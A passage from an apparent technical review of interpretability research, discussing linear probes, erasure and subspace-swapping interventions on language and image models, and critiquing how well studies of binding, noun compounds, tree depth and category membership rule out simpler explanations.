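The fourth column shows how little the word detectors achieve alone. If a method finds every word but assigns only three of the six attributes to the right person, its answer and the correct one share three of the nine propositions they contain between them, an overlap of 0.33. With random binding directions, the method got all six propositions right in 0% of texts, even on the templates. Assigning each attribute by an independent coin flip would get all six right in about one text in 64, so the random directions may have assigned both people's attributes to the same name, which always gives exactly three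 correct propositions.

Much of the drop on the Spanish texts comes from the word detectors. The food detector found exactly the right foods in only 58% of them, so the whole method can't be right in more than that. If the four detectors made their errors independently, they would all be right in about 35% of the Spanish texts and 68% of the English stories. Binding would then be right in roughly three quarters of those Spanish texts and four fifths of those English stories. Detection errors probably cluster in difficult texts, which would make these binding estimates somewhat too high.

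The binding measure came only from sentences about names and countries, but it also worked for foods and occupations. This is better evidence of a reusable way of joining parts than the change from templates to stories, which rewords the texts but keeps their facts. Feng and colleagues also chose the detectors' thresholds using validation stories in English and Spanish, so the detectors were not completely independent of the new text types they were tested on.

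The probe does more than predict the model's answer. When the researchers added "Always answer the opposite." before the stories, the share of texts for which the model's answers gave a fully correct set of propositions fell from 93% to 4%, while the probe's share stayed at 55%. After they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, its answers had an overlap of 0.00, but the probe still reached 0.68. In another test, gender stereotypes about occupations affected both methods, but the probe less.

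### Order as a rival to binding

The template always mentions the first person's country, food or occupation before the second person's, so a method that matches names to attributes by order of mention would score perfectly on it. The same strategy may work on many of the stories, if they finish describing one person before turning to the other. Replacing the binding directions with random ones doesn't test for this strategy, because random directions carry no usable order information either.

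Feng and colleagues tested five arrangements of two names and two countries. The probe did well on the four in which the names and countries appear in the same order, such as "Alice lives in France. Germany is where Bob lives." The fifth introduces Alice and Bob as friends, then gives the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", which reverses the order of the countries. The probe got both countries right in 44% of these order-conflict items. Matching names to countries by order would give 0%, and assigning each country at random would give 25%. The binding measure therefore reflects more than order, but order clearly affects it.

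In 78% of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. Across all the reversed texts, it therefore got both countries right in 44%, one right in about 44% and neither right in about 12%, so it assigned about 66% of individual countries to the right person. Requiring each person to have a different country raised the rate of fully correct answers to 76%, but it also raised chance from 25% to 50%, because only two answers are then possible.

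The failure may come partly from the language model. Feng and colleagues found that the model also did badly when asked directly about another reversed form, "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France." They suggest that the model's own representation of binding mixes meaning with order. In that case, a probe could reproduce the representation accurately and still give the wrong answer. Distance in the text seems to matter less, since inserting a phrase such as "a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants" between Alice and her country didn't reduce accuracy.

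### Longer lists and changing facts

Two people make an easy test, since each attribute has only one wrong owner. With three people, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third. Swapping the part of the activations in the 50 directions between two people made the model swap their countries, so those directions did contain information about the third person. Feng and colleagues suspect that the other directions add noise.

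Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found reason to expect more trouble with longer lists. They studied how nine models answer questions such as "What does Tim love?" after a list of people and foods. Earlier work on short lists concluded that models find the position of the relevant pair and look up the answer there. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two lists and copied an activation from the second run into the first.

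In the paper's example, the original list is Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie and Tim–tea. The second list pairs Ann with pie and puts her second, and the question is what Ann loves. If the copied activation carries a position, the model should answer "jam", the second food in the original list. If it carries the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points directly to the answer from the second list, the answer should be "pie".

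In a list of 20 groups with three items each, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the name and the direct pointer had more influence. A binding measure developed on texts about two people could therefore work well on short lists but lose accuracy in the middle of long ones, even if every word is familiar. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) decodes numerical indices for entities and relations from Llama-3 and Qwen3 activations, using random indices as a control. That control addresses memorisation, but ruling out order as an explanation would require texts where order and the correct binding conflict.

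Facts that change over the course of a text are another difficulty. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses probes on texts in which objects move in and out of boxes, and reports no consistent record of the contents of all the boxes in Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the final token. Accuracy can easily mislead on this task. If each of seven boxes contains three objects, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is correct for 18 of the 21 objects, or 86%, for each box.

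### Noun compounds read together or apart

Noun compounds allow a more direct test of whether reading the parts together adds anything. *How Is a “Kitchen Chair” like a “Farm Horse”?* (Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux, 2024) compared a model's activations for a compound with the average of its activations for the two nouns in separate sentences. For "war riots", these sentences are "It is a war" and "They are riots".

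For 60 compounds, 34 people had judged which of 18 relations, such as "made of" or "located in", were appropriate. The number of people who chose each relation gives every compound a vector of 18 numbers. The researchers trained a linear regression on 58 compounds to predict these vectors, then tested it on the other two. The test succeeds if the two predictions are closer to the correct vectors when paired correctly than when swapped, so guessing gives 50%. The models that represented the relations best did substantially better when they read the two nouns together.

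Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, applied the test to models that process text from left to right. GPT-2 and a small DeepSeek model did clearly better with the nouns together, but Phi-1 and LLaMA-3.2-3B performed similarly in both conditions. Kendrick and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and DeepSeek actively process the compound in context, while the other two can identify relations from the individual words.

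The averaging limits what the separate condition can measure. If $m$ and $h$ are the activations for the modifier and the head, the regression's prediction, up to a constant, is

$$W\,\frac{m + h}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} W m + \tfrac{1}{2} W h.$$

This adds one contribution from each noun and doesn't record which noun is the head. "Milk chocolate" and "chocolate milk" would get identical predictions if both nouns appeared in the same type of sentence. A high score in the separate condition must therefore come from adding cues from individual nouns. A material noun such as "brick" might suggest "made of", whatever the other noun is. Shwartz and Waterson found a similar reliance on single nouns in classifiers that failed when the head was new.

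When reading the nouns together adds little, the probe's score is poor evidence that the model combined them. A small gain isn't evidence that the model failed to combine them either, because the separate cues may already predict the judgments well and leave little room for improvement. In a second analysis, Kendrick and colleagues did find a benefit for LLaMA. Instead of training a probe, they checked whether compounds with the same relation had more similar activations. The correlation was significantly higher at almost every layer when the nouns appeared together. The two analyses might disagree because a regression can pick out weak cues about single nouns that have little effect on overall similarity.

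The similarity analysis also uses better-controlled items. It compares a compound such as "mountain breeze" with "kitchen breeze" and "mountain cabin", which have the same relation, and with "storm breeze" and "mountain magazine", which don't. All four share exactly one noun with "mountain breeze", so word overlap can't distinguish those with the same relation from those without it. However, the highest correlation among the four left-to-right models was only 0.21.

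A gain from reading the nouns together may arise because the model works out that a gas lamp uses gas, or because it recalls what "gas lamp" means from pretraining. Kendrick and colleagues propose testing novel compounds, which would help to separate these explanations. A larger set of compounds would also be useful, because the current 60 give 1,770 pairs but each compound appears in 59 of them, so the tests are far from independent.

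### Deeper trees

Test items can also be new in depth. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models drawings of small binary trees, in which each node branches into two until the bottom level, and labelled the nodes with random numbers. The models had to write out the shortest path from one node to another, or a path that visited three given nodes in order. The researchers then recorded the model's activation at each node label in its final answer.

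They first reduced the activations to their ten leading principal components and then fitted two probes. One predicts a node's depth, the number of steps from the root, as a linear function of its activation. The other predicts the tree distance between two nodes, meaning the number of steps along the branches that connect them, from

$$\| B(x_i - x_j) \|,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the reduced activations and training sets the matrix $B$. The structural probe for grammar in the earlier section on nonsense words uses the same idea.

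The training trees had one or two levels below the root, and the test trees had three or four. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the distance probe's predictions still correlated strongly with the true distances when the model had answered correctly. The correlation for depth was only about 0.2–0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance can be read from the relative positions of two activations, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root, which a larger tree can more easily disturb.

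That explanation is plausible, but depth was already hard to predict on held-out trees of the original size, where the correlation at the best layer was only 0.37. Deeper trees reduced it further. The order of the nodes in the model's answer could explain the distance probe's success more simply. Suppose the root is 5, its children are 0 and 3, the children of 0 are 6 and 2, and the children of 3 are 4 and 1.

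| Path in the answer | Places after the first node | Tree distance from the first node | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 5, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| 6, 0, 5, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 |

The first row is a shortest path from 6 to 4. On any shortest path, the tree distance between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the answer, however deep the tree. If the activation at place $t$ contains a component $t\,v$ for some fixed direction $v$, the distance probe can pick out this component and predict

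$$\| B(x_s - x_t) \| = |s - t| \, \| B v \|.$$

If $\| B v \| = 1$, the probe would get every distance on a shortest path right without any information about the tree, even in trees deeper than those in training. A node's place on the path doesn't determine its depth in the same way, because a path can go up, down or both.

Dawes and colleagues found that the probes worked better when the model's answer was correct, which they take as a hint that the model uses the structure. But the explanation based on place predicts the same result, because neighbouring labels in a wrong answer may not be neighbours in the tree, and place then stops predicting distance. The study also compares the probes with versions trained on shuffled nodes, but shuffling breaks the link between place and distance too, so the comparison can't rule out this explanation.

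The second row of the table, a path from 6 to 5 and then to 2, would allow a better test because the two occurrences of 0 are two places apart but have a tree distance of zero. Half of the examples have a second leg, and many of these paths double back, so the data should already contain many items where the two distances conflict. Dawes and colleagues show plots in which repeated nodes appear in related positions, but they chose these examples for their quality. Scoring all the repeated nodes separately would be more informative.

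Depth is sometimes easier to recover than distance. For mathematics problems, the researchers used another language model to work out which reasoning steps depended on which earlier ones, then trained new probes on the resulting graphs. For the reasoning model, depth had a correlation of 0.49 and distance only 0.29. Later steps usually build on earlier ones, so a step's position in the text is a natural cue for its depth here. New probes also did much better on depth (0.91) than on distance (0.37) on selected tasks from HiBench, a test of hierarchical reasoning.

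To test whether the model uses the probes' directions, Dawes and colleagues removed six dimensions from its activations, five from the distance probe and one from the depth probe, and had it answer again. For trees, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing the six leading principal components of the activations across the model's reasoning. The probes use only the ten leading components of the node activations, so their directions necessarily lie among those with the most variation. The principal components are therefore a more suitable comparison than six random directions, which are easy to outdo. The loss of accuracy shows that the removed directions mattered for writing the path, but it does not show whether they encoded the tree or the place in the answer.

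On the mathematics problems, removing the distance directions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for random directions. A chat model's accuracy fell by 33.8 points, compared with 6.2. In a HiBench task about common ancestors, removing the distance directions left the model with only 17 of its 33 correct answers, compared with 24 for random directions. Removing the distance directions also corrected 16 of the model's wrong answers, so its overall accuracy did not change. Dawes and colleagues treat the results outside the tree task as exploratory and caution that such removals can affect other information that correlates with the hierarchy.

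### Unseen combinations in image models

A 2026 study of image models examined what sort of representation lets linear probes handle unseen combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, describe each image by a list of concept values, such as its colour, shape and size. A representation is linearly factorised if the image's vector is a sum with one term for each value:

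$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of concept $i$, and $k$ is the number of concepts. Changing an image from red to blue then shifts its vector by the same amount regardless of shape.

Uselis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, generalisation to all combinations requires this structure, and also requires the shifts for different concepts to be at right angles. The proof covers concepts with two values and probes trained in a standard way. It assumes that probes classify every combination correctly after training on any permitted subset of the combinations, and that they give the same probabilities whichever subset they trained on. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition is demanding. A probe trained on one particular subset could succeed even if this condition isn't met, so good accuracy in an ordinary experiment doesn't imply perfect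 factorisation.

Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on pretrained image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, using 10% of the combinations in each dataset, and tested them on other combinations. They also restricted the encoders' vectors to the directions the probes used and measured how much of the variation a sum of concept vectors explained. The share explained was 0.4–0.6, compared with 0.12–0.42 for a random baseline. Encoders with a higher share were also more accurate on unseen combinations, and an untrained encoder scored low on both measures. However, the comparison is across existing models, so better training could have improved both without one causing the other.

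Adding separate cues could explain success on this test. Uselis and colleagues train one classifier for each concept and average their accuracies. In a perfectly factorised representation, each classifier needs only the term for its own concept, such as colour or shape. Lippl and Stachenfeld derived this additive form for linear probes. It is a good solution to the task, but it doesn't require the model to represent how the concepts relate to one another. The average can also hide errors on whole combinations. Six classifiers, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors, would all be right on only about 53% of the images.

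When an image contains two objects, its representation must also bind each attribute to the right object. A sum of terms for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" is the same for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle, so no probe, linear or not, could use that sum to tell the two images apart. The vector would need terms for colours in roles, such as "the left object is red", or for pairs of values. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concept values leaves out how attributes bind to objects, but argue that a capable system should at least recognise the separate concepts. To test binding as well, researchers could train probes on some pairs of coloured shapes and test them on new pairs, both as they are and with the colours swapped.

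## Interventions on the representation

A probe can pass every test described so far, including conflict items, even if the language model never uses the information the probe reads. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's output changes as predicted.

### Readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither), using data in which a given property could not help. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. They did the same with singular subjects and with singular objects.

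They then trained probes on the networks' sentence vectors to predict each property, using a lexical split. The table shows the accuracy for one recurrent network. Guessing gives 50%.

| Word vectors at the start | Property in the network's training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Varies | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pretrained | Constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
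| Random | Varies | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random | Constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

It made almost no difference whether the network could have used the property. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but even networks that started from random vectors encoded some of it. A parser sorted the sentences, and its tense labels matched the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the "constant" data.

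In one artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although the "c" was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller representations retained less of this information.

### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. Probe accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much removing that property worsened the predictions.

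They removed properties by repeated projection. A linear probe with weights $w$ first learns the property, and the researcher then subtracts the part of each activation that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

The next round trains a new probe on what is left, and the process continues until linear probes do no better than guessing.

As Ravichander and colleagues point out for a related method, removing a property gives stronger evidence when the model's performance holds than when it drops. A model that does just as well without the property didn't need it, but a drop may occur because the removal damaged something else. Dawes and colleagues' removal experiments on tree structure had the same ambiguity.

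The toy case with coloured shapes shows how this happens. The probe trained on four items put equal weight on colour and pattern because the two coincided. The table shows how much of each signal is left after removing the probe's direction. The colour signal is the "red" coordinate minus the "blue" one, and the pattern signal is "striped" minus "dotted".

| Item | Colour signal, before → after | Pattern signal, before → after |
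|---|---|---|
| Red striped square (training) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Red striped star (new) | 1 → 0.4 | 1 → 0.4 |
| Red dotted circle (conflict) | 1 → 1.2 | −1 → −0.8 |
| Blue striped square (conflict) | −1 → −1.2 | 1 → 0.8 |

After one round, no linear probe can separate the four training items, so the procedure stops. A network that used only pattern would now fail on those items, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network needed colour. Colour is also slightly stronger than before on the conflict items. Erasure therefore needs to be tested on conflict items as much as probing does.

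### Swapping part of an activation

A researcher can replace information in a representation with information from another input instead of deleting it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search.

The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the steps the network carries out, including some intermediate result. Next come two inputs, a base and a source. The hypothesis predicts what the output for the base should be if the intermediate result came from the source instead. The researcher runs the network on both inputs and replaces part of the base's activation:

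$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + Q Q^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The columns of $Q$ are orthogonal and span the subspace hypothesised to hold the intermediate result. Swapping changes only the part of the representation inside that subspace. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$, with the network's weights frozen, so that the outputs after swapping match the predictions as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

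A network with two hidden units shows why the directions matter. It computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 and 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two units add up to more than 1.8. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source (1, 1). Taking the value of p from the source should change the answer to "true". Copying only the first unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still "false", because the rotation spreads p across both units. Swapping along the rotated direction for p changes both units and gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is "true".

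Geiger and colleagues then studied a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both mismatched. Swapping the intermediate results for whether the first pair matched and whether the second pair matched worked up to 100% of the time, compared with at most 73% when they swapped groups of individual neurons. When they searched inside the subspace for the identity of the first object, swaps worked only about half the time, as guessing would, so the subspace appeared to encode whether the objects matched but not which objects they were.

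The result for BERT was different. The researchers used a version fine-tuned on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with an accuracy of 100%. But they could split this subspace into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of 97–98%, so it stored the pair of words rather than a relation between them. The 100% accuracy alone had left open which of the two was encoded, as it had with Levy and colleagues' word-pair classifiers.

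*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher proposes an algorithm first and then looks for it in the network. This search can confirm a hypothesis but won't produce alternatives to test against it.

### Dogs, corgis and an invented property

Most people who are told that dogs are "daxable" would probably conclude that corgis are too. They might reason that corgis are dogs, or judge by how much corgis resemble dogs. In the psychologist Steven Sloman's experiments, people extended new properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

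Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, taught language models that, for example, a robin can "dax", and tested which other animals the models extended this to. The models extended it more readily to members of the same category. Some of the animals outside the category were chosen for their similarity to the training animals, so this result is some evidence that category membership matters.

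Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Half of the 4,032 noun pairs matched a category with one of its members. The rest matched a category with a non-member that was either very similar or very dissimilar to it. They repeated this with two measures of similarity, one based on word vectors and the other on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. By the second measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to "bird" than a penguin is (0.82), so both are conflict items.

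The models' answers agreed with category membership 79–90% of the time. Their probability of answering "yes" also correlated with similarity, at 0.26–0.42 when similarity was measured with the word vectors and 0.59–0.68 when it was measured with the human judgments.

These correlations are weaker evidence that the models use similarity than they look, because members tend to be more similar to their category than outsiders are. If members and similar outsiders were equally close to the category, and the dissimilar outsiders were all further away, the answers of a model that used membership alone would still have a correlation of about 0.43 with similarity. The comparison within each group is more convincing. On average, the models gave "yes" a higher probability for similar members than for dissimilar ones, and likewise for outsiders.

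### What the subspaces carry

Rodriguez and colleagues then searched for a subspace that holds the intermediate result "B is a kind of A". They used a variant of the method from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns the subspace's dimension. If the hypothesis is right, copying this result from a question about birds and robins into one about fruit and puppies should change the second answer from "no" to "yes". The swaps worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B.

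In one experiment, the subspace was trained only on similar members and dissimilar outsiders, and it did much worse on dissimilar members and similar outsiders. This shows that the search tended to find similarity when the training pairs fit both similarity and membership. As in the toy case, it doesn't show that membership was missing from the representation.

The more informative experiment trained the subspace on all four kinds of pair, so that similarity alone could not solve the task. The table gives the best accuracy on all held-out pairs and on conflict pairs only.

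| Model | Word vectors: all pairs | Word vectors: conflict pairs | Human judgments: all pairs | Human judgments: conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The scores on conflict pairs are less impressive than they seem. The source and the base have the same correct answer half of the time, so a swap that changed nothing would still score about 0.5. It would help to report the success rate separately for swaps that should change the answer.

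The evidence supports some mixing of membership and similarity in the models, but it is not strong enough to show that they are "fundamentally entangled", as Rodriguez and colleagues conclude. The accuracies on all pairs are within 0.04 of the models' own accuracy on the questions, so the subspace may be passing on the models' own mistakes, such as treating a bee as a bird. Repeating the test on only the conflict pairs that the model answers correctly would show how much of the drop remains. The subspace might also contain distinct signals for membership and similarity, which a further search inside it could separate, as Geiger and colleagues did with the two words.

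Even so, the result points to a third possibility besides following the property and routing by resemblance. A model may do both at once, for example by adding them up. Let $m$ be 1 for members and 0 for outsiders, let $s$ be similarity, and suppose the model answers "yes" when

$$2m + 3s - 3.5 > 0.$$

The weights here are invented, but the similarities are those that Rodriguez and colleagues report for "bird".

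| Item | Member | Similarity | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle | yes | 0.95 | 1.35 | yes |
| Penguin | yes | 0.82 | 0.96 | yes |
| Bee | no | 0.92 | −0.74 | no |
| Cabinet | no | 0.08 | −3.26 | no |

All four answers are correct, including those for the penguin and the bee, although similarity affects every score. If the weight on membership dropped from 2 to 0.8, the penguin's score would fall to −0.24 and the model would get it wrong. Correct answers on conflict items therefore show that the property outweighs resemblance on those items, but resemblance can still affect the scores. Dasgupta and colleagues measured this continuum between rules and exemplars in small learners, and here it appears within a single model.

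### Pooling words and phrases

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) used an intervention that requires no training. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors of all the tokens in a word or phrase with a single vector, such as their average, and let the model continue with the shorter sequence. They argue that if the model has already combined the tokens into a stable unit, the replacement should do little harm.

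The researchers tested eight models on naming the word for a definition, giving a synonym and giving a more general term. They used only items that each model had originally answered correctly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two of the models lost on definitions when the researchers averaged the vectors.

| Depth of the layer | GPT-2 large, words | GPT-2 large, phrases | Qwen2.5 3B, words | Qwen2.5 3B, phrases |
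|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 89.9 | 12.3 | 94.4 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 78.2 | 8.6 | 89.9 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 42.1 | 4.0 | 74.7 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 24.2 | 0.4 | 62.2 |

Phrase-level pooling damaged the Gemma and Llama models so badly that Aljaafari and colleagues omit those results. They conclude that models combine meanings gradually across many layers rather than in a single layer.

The smaller losses in later layers have a simpler explanation, though. A language model predicts the next word from its last token, so the other tokens matter only while there are layers left in which the last token can draw on them. Pooling would therefore do less harm in later layers even if the model never formed phrases. The 62.2-point loss in Qwen's final layer fits this account, because averaging mixes the last token with the rest of its phrase. When the researchers kept only the last token of each phrase, the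 loss was 2.4 points.

A control experiment pooled random groups of tokens instead of the tokens of a word. A quarter of the way through a fine-tuned GPT-2 large, accuracy was 92.3% with words and 37.0% with random groups, so the tokens of a word clearly belong together more than random tokens do. But this control covers only words, and the stronger claims about composition depend on phrases. A fairer comparison for phrases would pool equally long runs of neighbouring tokens that cross phrase boundaries.

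The results are still a reason for caution about probing studies that average activations over a phrase or sentence, because a probe may read a property from the average even when the model can't perform its own task using that average.

### Which facts support new learning

Another way to test whether readable information matters is to check whether the model can build on it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and replaced the answers with arbitrary words, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned each model on some places, including Paris, without explaining the rule, then tested whether it gave "crab" for Munich.

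Before fine-tuning, a linear probe was trained to predict the original answer, here the continent, from the activation at the place name. The experiment covered 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The better the probe did on a relation, the better the fine-tuned model generalised to new subjects, with correlations of 0.87–0.92 within each model.

The correlation between the probe's accuracy and generalisation remained at 0.70–0.82 after the researchers controlled jointly for how well the model recalled the original facts, how many answers the relation had, how many subjects the model was fine-tuned on, and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus. The correlation between recall and generalisation fell from 0.63–0.74 to 0.40–0.58 when they controlled for the probe's accuracy. In one model, they also reassigned the labels at random and replaced the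 animals with words from 13 other categories, and the correlation between the probe's accuracy and generalisation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

The probe also helped predict individual mistakes. If a model answered "zebra" for Munich, the researchers translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three answers. The probe's top three included 21.5% of the models' wrong answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers. The original model's own top three included 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

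This is good evidence that probe accuracy is related to what a model can learn next. But it is only a correlation across relations, because nobody changed how readable a relation was, and it doesn't distinguish property use from routing. If European cities have similar activations, a probe will find the continent easily, and a model that has learned "crab" for Paris will give the same answer for Munich because the two cities' activations are similar.

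The four controls don't include how tightly subjects with the same answer cluster. The error analysis compares the probe with a vote among the five nearest subjects. The probe explained more errors, but it had three guesses per error and the vote had only one. Adding nearest-neighbour accuracy as a fifth control would be a better test, as would scoring places whose nearest neighbours are on another continent.

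### When the intervention itself overfits

Distributed alignment search is also trained, so it can go wrong in the same ways as a probe. Choosing a 256-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768 dimensions means fitting 256 × 512 = 131,072 free parameters. Geiger and colleagues report accuracy on the same pairs they used for training, so their perfect scores don't show that the subspaces work on new pairs.

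The search was tested on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. This is a serious concern for language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions.

Rodriguez and colleagues took more precautions. They tested on held-out pairs and repeated the search with "yes" and "no" replaced by the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". Accuracy was always lower with these words, so the search couldn't impose an arbitrary mapping as easily. But the 4,032 pairs came from only 44 categories, and they trained on 3,000 of the pairs, so nearly every test category must also have occurred in training. The subspace may encode where particular categories such as birds and vehicles lie, rather than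 a general "is a kind of" relation. Similarly, the BERT hypernym probe did well on new members of familiar categories but badly on new categories.

A swap can also produce a combination of values that never occurs when the model processes real text, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this problem.

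A stricter version of the corgi experiment would train the subspace on some categories, such as birds and fruit, and test it on others, such as vehicles and tools. The test pairs would include atypical members and non-members that resemble members, and the score would count only swaps that should change the answer.
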